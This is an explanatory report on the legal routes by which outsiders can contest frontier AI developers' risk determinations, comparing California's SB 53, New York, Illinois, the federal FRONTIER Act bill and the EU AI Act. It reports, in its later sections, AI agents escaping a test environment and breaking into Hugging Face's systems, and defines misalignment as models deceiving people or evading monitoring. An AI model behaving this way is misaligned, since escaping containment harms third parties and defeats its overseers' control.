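# Letting outside parties contest an AI developer's risk determinations

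## What does an outsider contest when disputing an AI developer's risk determination?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. The conclusion they record is called a risk determination. They may conclude that the model is safe, that its risk is low, or that its abilities fall below a danger threshold. Outside parties sometimes think this conclusion is wrong. They are people or groups other than the developer, its contractors and the government, such as academics, campaigners, or people who fear that the model will harm them.

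Most risk determinations rest on a safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which risks it tests for and which safeguards each level of risk requires. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act among the laws that have built on company frameworks. A dispute over whether a company followed its own framework can therefore now be a legal one.

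### From threat model to published report

Companies name the steps differently but follow much the same process. The developer of an invented model, Heron, starts with a threat model, an account of who might use Heron to do harm, by what means and how badly. It settles on a person with undergraduate training in biology who wants to make a known pathogen. This choice is already a judgement, because a developer that worries only about amateurs will not test how much Heron helps a skilled team. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and the company looks for it in four areas: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Dangers outside such lists can easily go unexamined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray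 and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified.

In the capability tests that follow, Heron answers 74 per cent of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly, above the 70 per cent threshold the developer had set beforehand for a closer look. The developer then recruits 40 novices to attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure. The 20 given Heron complete six of the ten stages on average, and the 20 given only a search engine complete five. Both results may understate what Heron can do, since the testers may have prompted it badly and users may later find better ways to prompt it. For this reason, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

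The developer must now compare these results with its threshold, which is "meaningful help" to a novice. It has to judge whether one extra stage in ten is meaningful, and with twenty people in each group, the gap could also be chance. Heron's developer decides that it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, so it treats the model as having done so. Real developers are fairly open about how much discretion this step involves. OpenAI describes its threshold decisions as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". When Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds, it added that ruling the threshold out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

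Crossing a threshold seldom settles the risk determination, because the developer can add safeguards. Heron gets a filter that blocks 96 per cent of the dangerous requests in a test set, and the developer judges the remaining risk acceptable. The standard for acceptable risk can also be loose. One factor Google considers is whether other public models have similar abilities and few safeguards, in which case releasing its own model adds little risk. A determination about one company's model can therefore depend on how poorly other companies safeguard theirs.

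The developer's own leaders sign off on the risk determination. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, who afterwards inform the board and a separate trust that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the argument for it relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

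The developer publishes a report last, usually with redactions. Anthropic discloses the existence of each redaction and tries to give a brief reason, which may be legal duties, trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It promises a full outside review of a report only if a model can largely automate AI research and the redactions are so heavy that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusion. The company's own officers, board or trust decide whether both conditions are met, although the trust may also ask for a review at other times.

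OpenAI's decision on its Astra model followed this route. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for cyberattack capability in its framework. A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a single broad goal. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and had gone from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. It is debatable whether these results amount to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

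OpenAI concluded in the same announcement that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, Astra had refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for an earlier model. The safeguards also included monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced functions. But the announcement did not state what refusal rate would have been too low, so an outsider could have accepted every number in it and still disputed that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released Astra two days later, together with a *Safety overview* (2026).

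### Four grounds of challenge

Someone who objects to Heron's release could be making any of four complaints:

- **Missing determination.** The developer made no proper determination, or did not publish one. It might have released Heron with no report at all, or put it to work inside the company without testing it.
- **Framework breach.** The developer broke its own framework. Suppose it had promised that outside biologists would test Heron before release, and they did so a month after.
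- **Misleading statement.** The developer told the public something false or deceptive about the determination, for example that independent experts had "confirmed" Heron's safety when they had seen only an early version.
- **Wrong conclusion.** The developer did and disclosed everything it had promised, but the evidence does not support its finding that the risk is acceptable.

A reader with no training in biology or machine learning can judge much of the first three complaints from documents. The main evidence for a missing determination is a release date and whether a report exists. Judging a framework breach mainly means comparing the framework's text with a record of what the company did, and judging a misleading statement mainly means comparing the public claim with what the company knew when it made it. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its policy. About once a year, it commissions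 a third party to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments, and it limits that check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

These complaints are not easy to make, though, because of how the documents are written. Google promises a full capability assessment before a model's first external release, but for later versions only if the model has become materially more capable and the change could undermine the earlier justification. Whether a new assessment was due can therefore itself be a technical question. Framework breaches are hard to establish when the commitments are vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important steps like pausing development, and that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. SB 53 obliges large developers to comply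 with the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but what counts as a violation was still legally unclear when Stelling and colleagues wrote. That uncertainty matters in practice, since the 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex centred on an alleged framework breach.

Frameworks also change, so a challenger has to establish which version applied at the time and whether the disputed sentence was a promise at all. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework while applying it to Astra. Anthropic's original policy, according to GovAI, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and describes the goals in its safety roadmap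 as public goals, not "hard commitments". If the challenge is about misleading statements, the company usually holds the best documents, such as internal test results and emails.

An outsider may instead argue that the developer's conclusion is wrong. Heron's filter, for example, stops 96 per cent of dangerous requests, but a critic points out that a determined user will try more than once. If every attempt has a 4 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 per cent. The developer replies that the attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches one wording tends to catch similar ones. It adds that it closes suspicious accounts long before the fiftieth try, and that one answer is not enough to make a pathogen. The critic answers that people can open new accounts. The framework alone can't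 settle this dispute, which requires data on how the filter fails and some knowledge of how much help a novice needs.

Experts may still disagree about whether a developer's conclusion is wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field and attributes it to the pace of technical change. A judge or official who has to rule on the conclusion therefore cannot simply check whether the developer used the accepted method.

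A safety case would give the critic more to contest. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the argument starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and must justify the developer's framework, including the choice of thresholds, as well as show that the developer followed it. A company can fully comply with a lax framework and still release a dangerous model. The paper also reports the objection that safety cases can create false assurance, since a sound one is hard to write and hard to review. In September 2026, OpenAI still called them an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a goal it was building towards, and wrote that it was working on a framework to codify the practices involved.

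### The forms a challenge can take

What an outsider can do about any of these complaints depends on who has to listen.

| Form of challenge | Who responds | What the challenger can get |
|---|---|---|
| Published rebuttal | The developer, if it wishes | A correction, or public pressure |
| Complaint to an official | A regulator or prosecutor, who may do nothing | An investigation or a penalty |
| Petition the official must answer | A regulator with a legal duty to reply | A reasoned decision, often open to appeal in court |
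| Suit against the developer | A court | An order to comply, a penalty or damages |
| Suit against the regulator | A court | An order to act or to reconsider |
| Complaint to a standing committee | A permanent body that hears complaints from the public | Published findings and recommendations |

Anyone can publish a rebuttal or write to an official, but going to court is harder. Whether an outsider can sue depends mostly on standing and a private right of action. Standing is the stake in a dispute that a person must show before a court will hear the case. A private right of action is a statutory right that lets private parties, not only officials, sue over a breach.

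The form of a challenge also affects which complaints can succeed. A published rebuttal can argue directly that a conclusion is wrong, and readers can judge the argument for themselves. A court hearing a suit against a regulator usually considers only whether the official's decision was lawful and reasonable, and within those limits it tends to accept the official's technical judgement, a practice lawyers call deference. With AI, the developer normally makes the risk determination. If no regulator has decided anything, the court has no official decision to review, and the outsider has to argue that the regulator had a duty to act.

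### The case for outside challenge, and the case against

The argument for letting outsiders contest a risk determination begins with the developer's conflict of interest. The developer judges its own product, earns money if the answer is "safe", and may see rivals release first if it hesitates. Internal checks could offset these pressures, but Stelling and colleagues found them weak in 2025, when seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some developers have since admitted outside assessors, as OpenAI did in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, though a company that invites its assessors also sets the terms of the assessment.

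Officials are the obvious alternative to developers as judges of risk, but they may not act, because they lack staff or expertise or have political reasons to leave a large company alone. An outsider with a right to an answer can force someone to consider the matter. Anthropic itself writes that its safety recommendations for the industry would best be implemented through third parties with the power to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. This supports taking the final decision away from developers, but not letting any member of the public start a case, because the third parties Anthropic has in mind are regulators, auditors and standards bodies.

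The drawbacks of these challenges are cost and delay. Lawsuits often take years, while only weeks passed between OpenAI's August warning about Astra and the model's release, so a court could easily rule on a model that its developer has already replaced. If a challenge blocked a release until it was decided, even a weak complaint would delay the model, which would give competitors, people hoping for a settlement and opponents of AI in general a reason to file one. Delay also harms safety when the model helps defenders find and repair flaws in software. But some of the harms at issue could be irreversible, and a ruling would be of little use after one had occurred.

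To test properly whether a developer's conclusion is wrong, a challenger needs the evaluation results, the details of the safeguards and perhaps the prompts that defeated them. Some of this information is secret because it is commercially valuable or would help an attacker. Letting a few cleared experts review it confidentially eases the problem, but the wider public still has to take their word.

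Letting outsiders contest risk determinations could also make developers less candid. Opponents can quote a developer that writes "we cannot rule this out", and a developer that promises a specific test may later fail to run it. If outsiders can sue over broken promises, the easiest defence is to promise less. A law could address this by setting the minimum contents of a framework, so that developers can't protect themselves by being vague. Without that minimum, a right to challenge breaches of a framework may well lead to worse frameworks.

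### Why the evidence comes from environmental law

Several of these arguments depend on factual questions: whether outsiders mostly bring serious cases or nuisance ones, whether letting private parties sue makes officials work harder or leave the work to them, and whether a court can cope with disputed science. There have been too few disputes over AI determinations, all too recent, to answer these questions.

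Environmental law has let outside parties bring challenges for half a century. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, the US Congress gave private citizens the right to enforce pollution rules by suing a polluter or an agency that has neglected a duty, and it later added similar rights to other statutes. In Europe and beyond, the Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives the public rights to environmental information, participation in decisions and access to justice. Its Compliance Committee has examined complaints from the public against member countries since the early 2000s. Researchers have had time to count the cases under both systems and study who brought them and what followed.

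Environmental disputes are also close in subject matter to disputes over AI risk. Polluters with permits under the US Clean Water Act measure their own discharges and file reports, which outsiders can compare with the permit, as they might compare a developer's conduct with its framework. Other environmental disputes are about forecasts of harm from incomplete evidence, and these are closer to disputes over whether a developer reached the wrong conclusion about a model. The comparison is weakest in two respects. AI frameworks are more likely to use words like "meaningful" or "sufficient" than the numerical limits usually found in discharge permits. Also, people who fish in a polluted river can tell a court how the pollution has harmed them, while the gravest harms that frontier developers test for have not happened to anyone yet.

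## Who may challenge a determination under current AI law?

None of the three US state laws on frontier AI gives the public a right to sue a developer over a risk determination. The European Union lets anyone complain about many AI products, but only companies that build on general-purpose models can use its complaints procedure for those models, including the most capable ones. Everyone else can read what a developer must publish and send objections to an official, who usually doesn't have to issue a decision.

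### California's SB 53

Of the three laws, only California's is already in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release the model. The assessments concern catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, because a model gave expert help with a weapon, committed a serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control.

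Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, breaks its own framework or fails to report a serious incident. It can also be penalized for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The law does not penalize a wrong conclusion honestly reached. The state could seek a penalty if Heron's developer skipped a test it had promised, but not if the developer ran every promised test and then judged that one extra laboratory stage in ten was not "meaningful help", even if many biologists disagreed. A framework must describe how the developer defines its thresholds, but the developer chooses where to set them.

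Under the enforcement clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". An outsider who suspects a framework breach, as critics did in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, can write to the attorney general, who may ignore the letter. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The clause does not mention court orders to run a missing test or withdraw a model. It also applies only to large developers, so a smaller one could break the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which covers both, without facing this penalty.

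SB 53 lets anyone report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, with the date and the reasons it qualifies. Most qualifying incidents involve harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or after the developer loses control of it. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A critic who merely thinks that Heron's filter is too weak can't use this channel, because that isn't an incident.

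The office "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" those from the public, but it does not have to reply to either. The California Legislature also exempted the reports from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report, but with only anonymised and aggregated information, so someone who reports an incident may never learn the outcome. Developers also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and those are confidential too. If Heron's developer used the model only internally, outsiders would probably not see the risk determination.

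Unlike the New York and Illinois laws, SB 53 does not expressly forbid private suits, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. A closing provision also preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law". A private party could therefore argue that a breach of SB 53 is also unlawful under some broader California statute, but would have to meet that statute's conditions for suing. SB 53 itself gives a right to sue only to employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. If their employer punishes them for reporting a danger or a violation, they can seek a court order and recover their legal fees. The court must decide whether the employee had reasonable cause for the report, but it need not decide whether the model was safe.

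### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in early July 2026, takes effect in stages from the same date. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, shows that both closely follow California's law. They apply to the same models and the same large companies, and also require frameworks and reports on each new model. Their deadline for reporting a critical incident is shorter, at 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, and their penalties are higher, at up to $3 million for each repeat violation.

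For outsiders, the most important difference is the bar on private suits. Both laws leave enforcement to the state attorney general and, according to Wilson Sonsini, expressly rule out a private right of action. US courts have sometimes inferred a right to sue from a statute that did not mention one, and an express bar prevents this. It may also weaken claims under other laws that rely on a breach of either one.

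Illinois will give outsiders better evidence from 2028, when a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to report on whether it has substantially complied, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Someone who suspected that Heron's developer had skipped a promised test could then check whether the auditor had found the same thing, and quote any such finding to the attorney general. The duty to have a framework also starts in 2028, so until then Illinois has no framework breach to penalise.

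### The federal FRONTIER Act bill

A bill in Congress could replace much of this state law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the US Attorney General seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general who opted in could do the same, but a court would pause their case if the federal government sued over the same violations.

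Under the bill, the public could confidentially report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who "may review" the reports, the same wording as in California's law. The bill provides for few private suits. A person seriously injured by an assessor's wilful misconduct, or a representative of someone injured or killed by it, could sue the assessor. A developer could ask a court to review a final emergency order that restricted its model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and could sue if officials imposed such a restriction without following the bill's emergency procedure. Outsiders would have no matching right to sue when the government is too lenient with a model.

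Unlike the state laws, the bill would have an outside organisation judge whether the developer's conclusion is right. Over a three-year period, developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. Members of the public could not demand an assessment or an emergency order. If they thought a published assessment was too heavily redacted, they would have to persuade a federal or state official to request a review of the redactions.

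The bill would penalise false information in some of a developer's filings with the government, but it is weaker than SB 53 on misleading statements to the public. Its ban covers only the report that accompanies a model, and only what the developer knows to be false or misleading, while SB 53 also covers statements made elsewhere, such as in an interview or a press release. This difference matters because the bill's pre-emption clause would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. That would most likely displace the core of all three state laws. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so a claim that a company had deceived its customers might survive. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), by the policy group Future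 of Privacy Forum, compared the state laws with an earlier discussion draft of the bill. That draft limited pre-emption to three years, but the July bill has no time limit.

The bill has made little visible progress. In early September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by 17 September.

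### The European Union's complaint procedures

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as Heron, from an AI system, the product people use, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. Who may complain depends largely on this distinction. Under the Act's general complaints provision (activeMind.legal, *Article 85*), "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, usually a national regulator. Complainants do not have to show that the infringement harmed them. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision work, but Article 85 does not oblige it to investigate or give a reasoned decision. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, people can go to court if the authority does not handle their complaint or does not tell them about its progress within three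 months.

For some systems, the responsible authority is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. At the end of July 2026, the Commission offered three ways to contact the office online. The *AI Act complaints tool* is the general one, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists affected individuals, consumers and public interest organisations among its possible users. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, the tool handles complaints about systems whose provider also developed the underlying model and about systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Complainants must give their names and describe the alleged infringement in detail. According to the instructions, they will receive a reference number, and a notice if the complaint falls outside the office's remit, but the instructions don't commit the office to issuing a decision on complaints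 within its remit.

The same instructions exclude complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. Article 55 covers models capable enough to be classed as posing systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties bear most directly on a frontier developer's risk determination. A biologist who thinks that Heron's developer has underestimated how much the model helps novices therefore cannot use the general tool to complain about that. She could complain about the company's own Heron chatbot, but only under a rule for AI systems, such as the duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI.

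A separate procedure covers Articles 53 to 55, and only downstream providers can use it. These are companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model, usually another company's. Under Article 89(2), described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they must explain why they qualify and give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. *Article 89* also allows them to include information they have gathered themselves. A software firm that had found a way around Heron's filter could submit its own tests and argue that the developer had not adequately reduced the risk. Its complaint would be that the developer reached the wrong conclusion, and none of the US state laws would allow the attorney general to pursue a developer on that ground alone.

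Few downstream providers may want to complain. They are likely to care most about the technical documents they need and the model's price and reliability. PPC Land points out that a complaint would put the firm's name in a file that its supplier could read and that the Commission keeps for ten years after closing the case. A campaign group might try to qualify by releasing a small application built on Heron, since the Act's definition of a provider includes those who offer a system free of charge. The AI Office could object that the group built the application only to gain a right to complain, and it is unclear whether that would matter.

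Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. The Commission selects the panel's members for their expertise and independence from AI companies. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to. Outsiders can try to interest panel members in their evidence, but Article 90 gives them no right to demand an alert or to learn why the panel decided against one.

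If the AI Office takes up a complaint or an alert, it can use powers it has had since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks and, in serious cases, request that the developer withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office prefers to start with talks about a developer's practices, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and describes as a "first tool of choice" (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, 2026). It may use its formal powers if these talks prove insufficient. The complaint procedures give complainants no place in the talks. Only people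 who work with a developer can use the European Commission's *AI Act whistleblower tool* to report it anonymously and follow the progress of their report.

### When a company decides that its own system is not high-risk

EU law gives the public more scope to dispute a different kind of risk conclusion. Under Article 6, AI systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, normally count as high-risk and carry extra duties. But a provider can conclude that its own system is exempt because it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance if it only performs a narrow procedural task or polishes work a person has already finished. Systems that profile people can never qualify for this exception. The provider must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market and show the document to authorities on request.

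Article 80 of the EU AI Act lets market surveillance authorities overrule a provider's conclusion that its system is not high-risk. If an authority has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk, it must evaluate the classification. If it finds that the provider was wrong, it must require the provider to meet the high-risk rules, and it can fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid them. Suppose a company says its recruitment software merely sorts applications by job title, but a rejected applicant has evidence that recruiters never open the ones it puts last. The applicant can complain under Article 85 that the software is high-risk, and the authority decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

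For now, such a complaint would achieve little. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, an authority that reclassified the recruitment software would have no high-risk duties to enforce against its provider. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery, the Omnibus postponed the duties to 2 August 2028. According to PPC Land, it also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems inside the largest online platforms and gave the office powers to carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. But the complaints procedure for general-purpose models, which the Commission published after these changes, is still open only to downstream providers.

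### Suits by European consumer groups

In principle, consumer groups approved by an EU member state can sue AI companies for breaching the AI Act. Article 110 of the Act added it to the list of laws that these groups can enforce on consumers' behalf under the Representative Actions Directive of 2020. They can seek compensation or an order to stop an infringement. To get an order, they do not have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was negligent. A group could, for example, sue a chatbot provider that hid from customers that they were talking to a machine.

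A suit over Heron's risk assessment would be harder. The group would have to show that the infringement harmed, or could harm, the collective interests of consumers, but a pathogen would endanger everyone, whether or not they use the model. The developer could also cite Article 88, which gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The group could reply that Article 88 only divides work among public authorities and does not affect private suits. The AI Act does not clearly settle this. An AI safety charity would also first need approval as a consumer organisation. To sue in another member state under the directive, it would have to be a non-profit with at least a year of public work protecting consumers.

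### Who can act on each ground

| Regime | Missing determination | Framework breach | Misleading statement | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | No one |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | No one |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Attorney general | Attorney general, from 2028 | Attorney general | No one |
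| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Federal and opted-in state attorneys general | Federal and opted-in state attorneys general | The same officials, for knowing falsehoods in a model's report or false information in some government filings | Licensed assessor; Commerce Secretary if the risk is imminent |
| EU, systemic-risk models | AI Office; downstream providers can complain | AI Office, if the breach also violates the Act | AI Office, for misleading answers to its requests | AI Office; downstream providers can complain and the scientific panel can send an alert |
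| EU, "not high-risk" systems (duties mostly from December 2027) | Market surveillance authority; anyone can complain | Not applicable | Market surveillance authority, for misclassification to avoid the rules | Market surveillance authority; anyone can complain |

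## What happened when outsiders challenged AI developers?

Outsiders have had little success in disputing frontier developers' risk determinations. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, but no official is known to have ruled on it. In November, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop five developers from building more capable models, but they face serious doubts about whether they can sue. State attorneys general have gone further, mostly by using general consumer law.

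### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, one level below "Critical", under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI described the rating as a precaution because it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, and said it was "activating the associated safeguards". The framework bars OpenAI from releasing a High model until safeguards are in place, as Fortune (2026) reported that week.

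Some of these safeguards stop users from misusing a model, for instance by limiting who can reach its most advanced functions. Others protect against misalignment, where the model itself works against its developer's intentions by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The framework lists misalignment safeguards as a condition of large-scale internal use for models rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without these safeguards. The group argued that OpenAI had also violated SB 53, which had taken effect in January.

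Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the Midas Project had misread it. OpenAI said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company had explained this in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It added that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

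Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That would have been easy, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. OpenAI's condition is reasonable as policy, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to do damage. But it is less convincing as an account of what the framework already meant, because OpenAI published it only when it relied on it to release the model.

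The disagreement over wording also changed what an outsider would have to prove. If the framework required misalignment safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity, an investigator would only have to find out whether OpenAI had them. On OpenAI's reading, the investigator must also decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI holds most of the evidence on that question and has no settled test for it. A complaint that OpenAI broke its promise would then depend partly on showing that it reached the wrong conclusion about the model, which SB 53 does not penalise.

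California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have settled the question. His office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, Bonta had announced no penalty, lawsuit or finding in OpenAI's favour over the release. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. Other developers still do not know whether they can read an unwritten condition into a framework after publishing it.

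### What the state attorneys general did

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in court on 1 June, accuses OpenAI, and its chief executive Sam Altman personally, of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT and creating a public nuisance. It contrasts OpenAI's marketing, including the statement that safety is "core to our mission", with allegations that the chatbot helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. These claims concern a consumer product, and Florida did not need SB 53 or any other AI law to bring them.

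In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts, including Florida's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents, including records of earlier intrusions and of any concerns about safeguards in testing. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop testing its models on advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it could keep the tests under control. The letter was not a court order, so OpenAI could lawfully have refused to stop the tests. The request to preserve documents was harder to ignore, because courts can punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit. The attorneys general drew their account of the intrusion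 from public sources, so a campaign group could have written much the same letter, though without the threat of a state lawsuit.

In September, Florida also asked the judge in its consumer case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a request still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Such an order would give outsiders a say in every new model, which no US law yet does. After the filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), links the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access, rather than to Florida's request, and says it ended on 1 October. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October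 over alleged self-harm and violence linked to ChatGPT. They also want a court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that these are aligned with human values.

California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". These allegations are close to the misleading statements and framework breaches that SB 53 covers, but he sued under the state's nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The case centres on the Hugging Face intrusion, so it is unlikely to settle what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

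The UCL lets Bonta ask for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, a remedy that SB 53's penalty clause does not mention. The UCL's penalties are far smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted a violation for each person OpenAI had misled.

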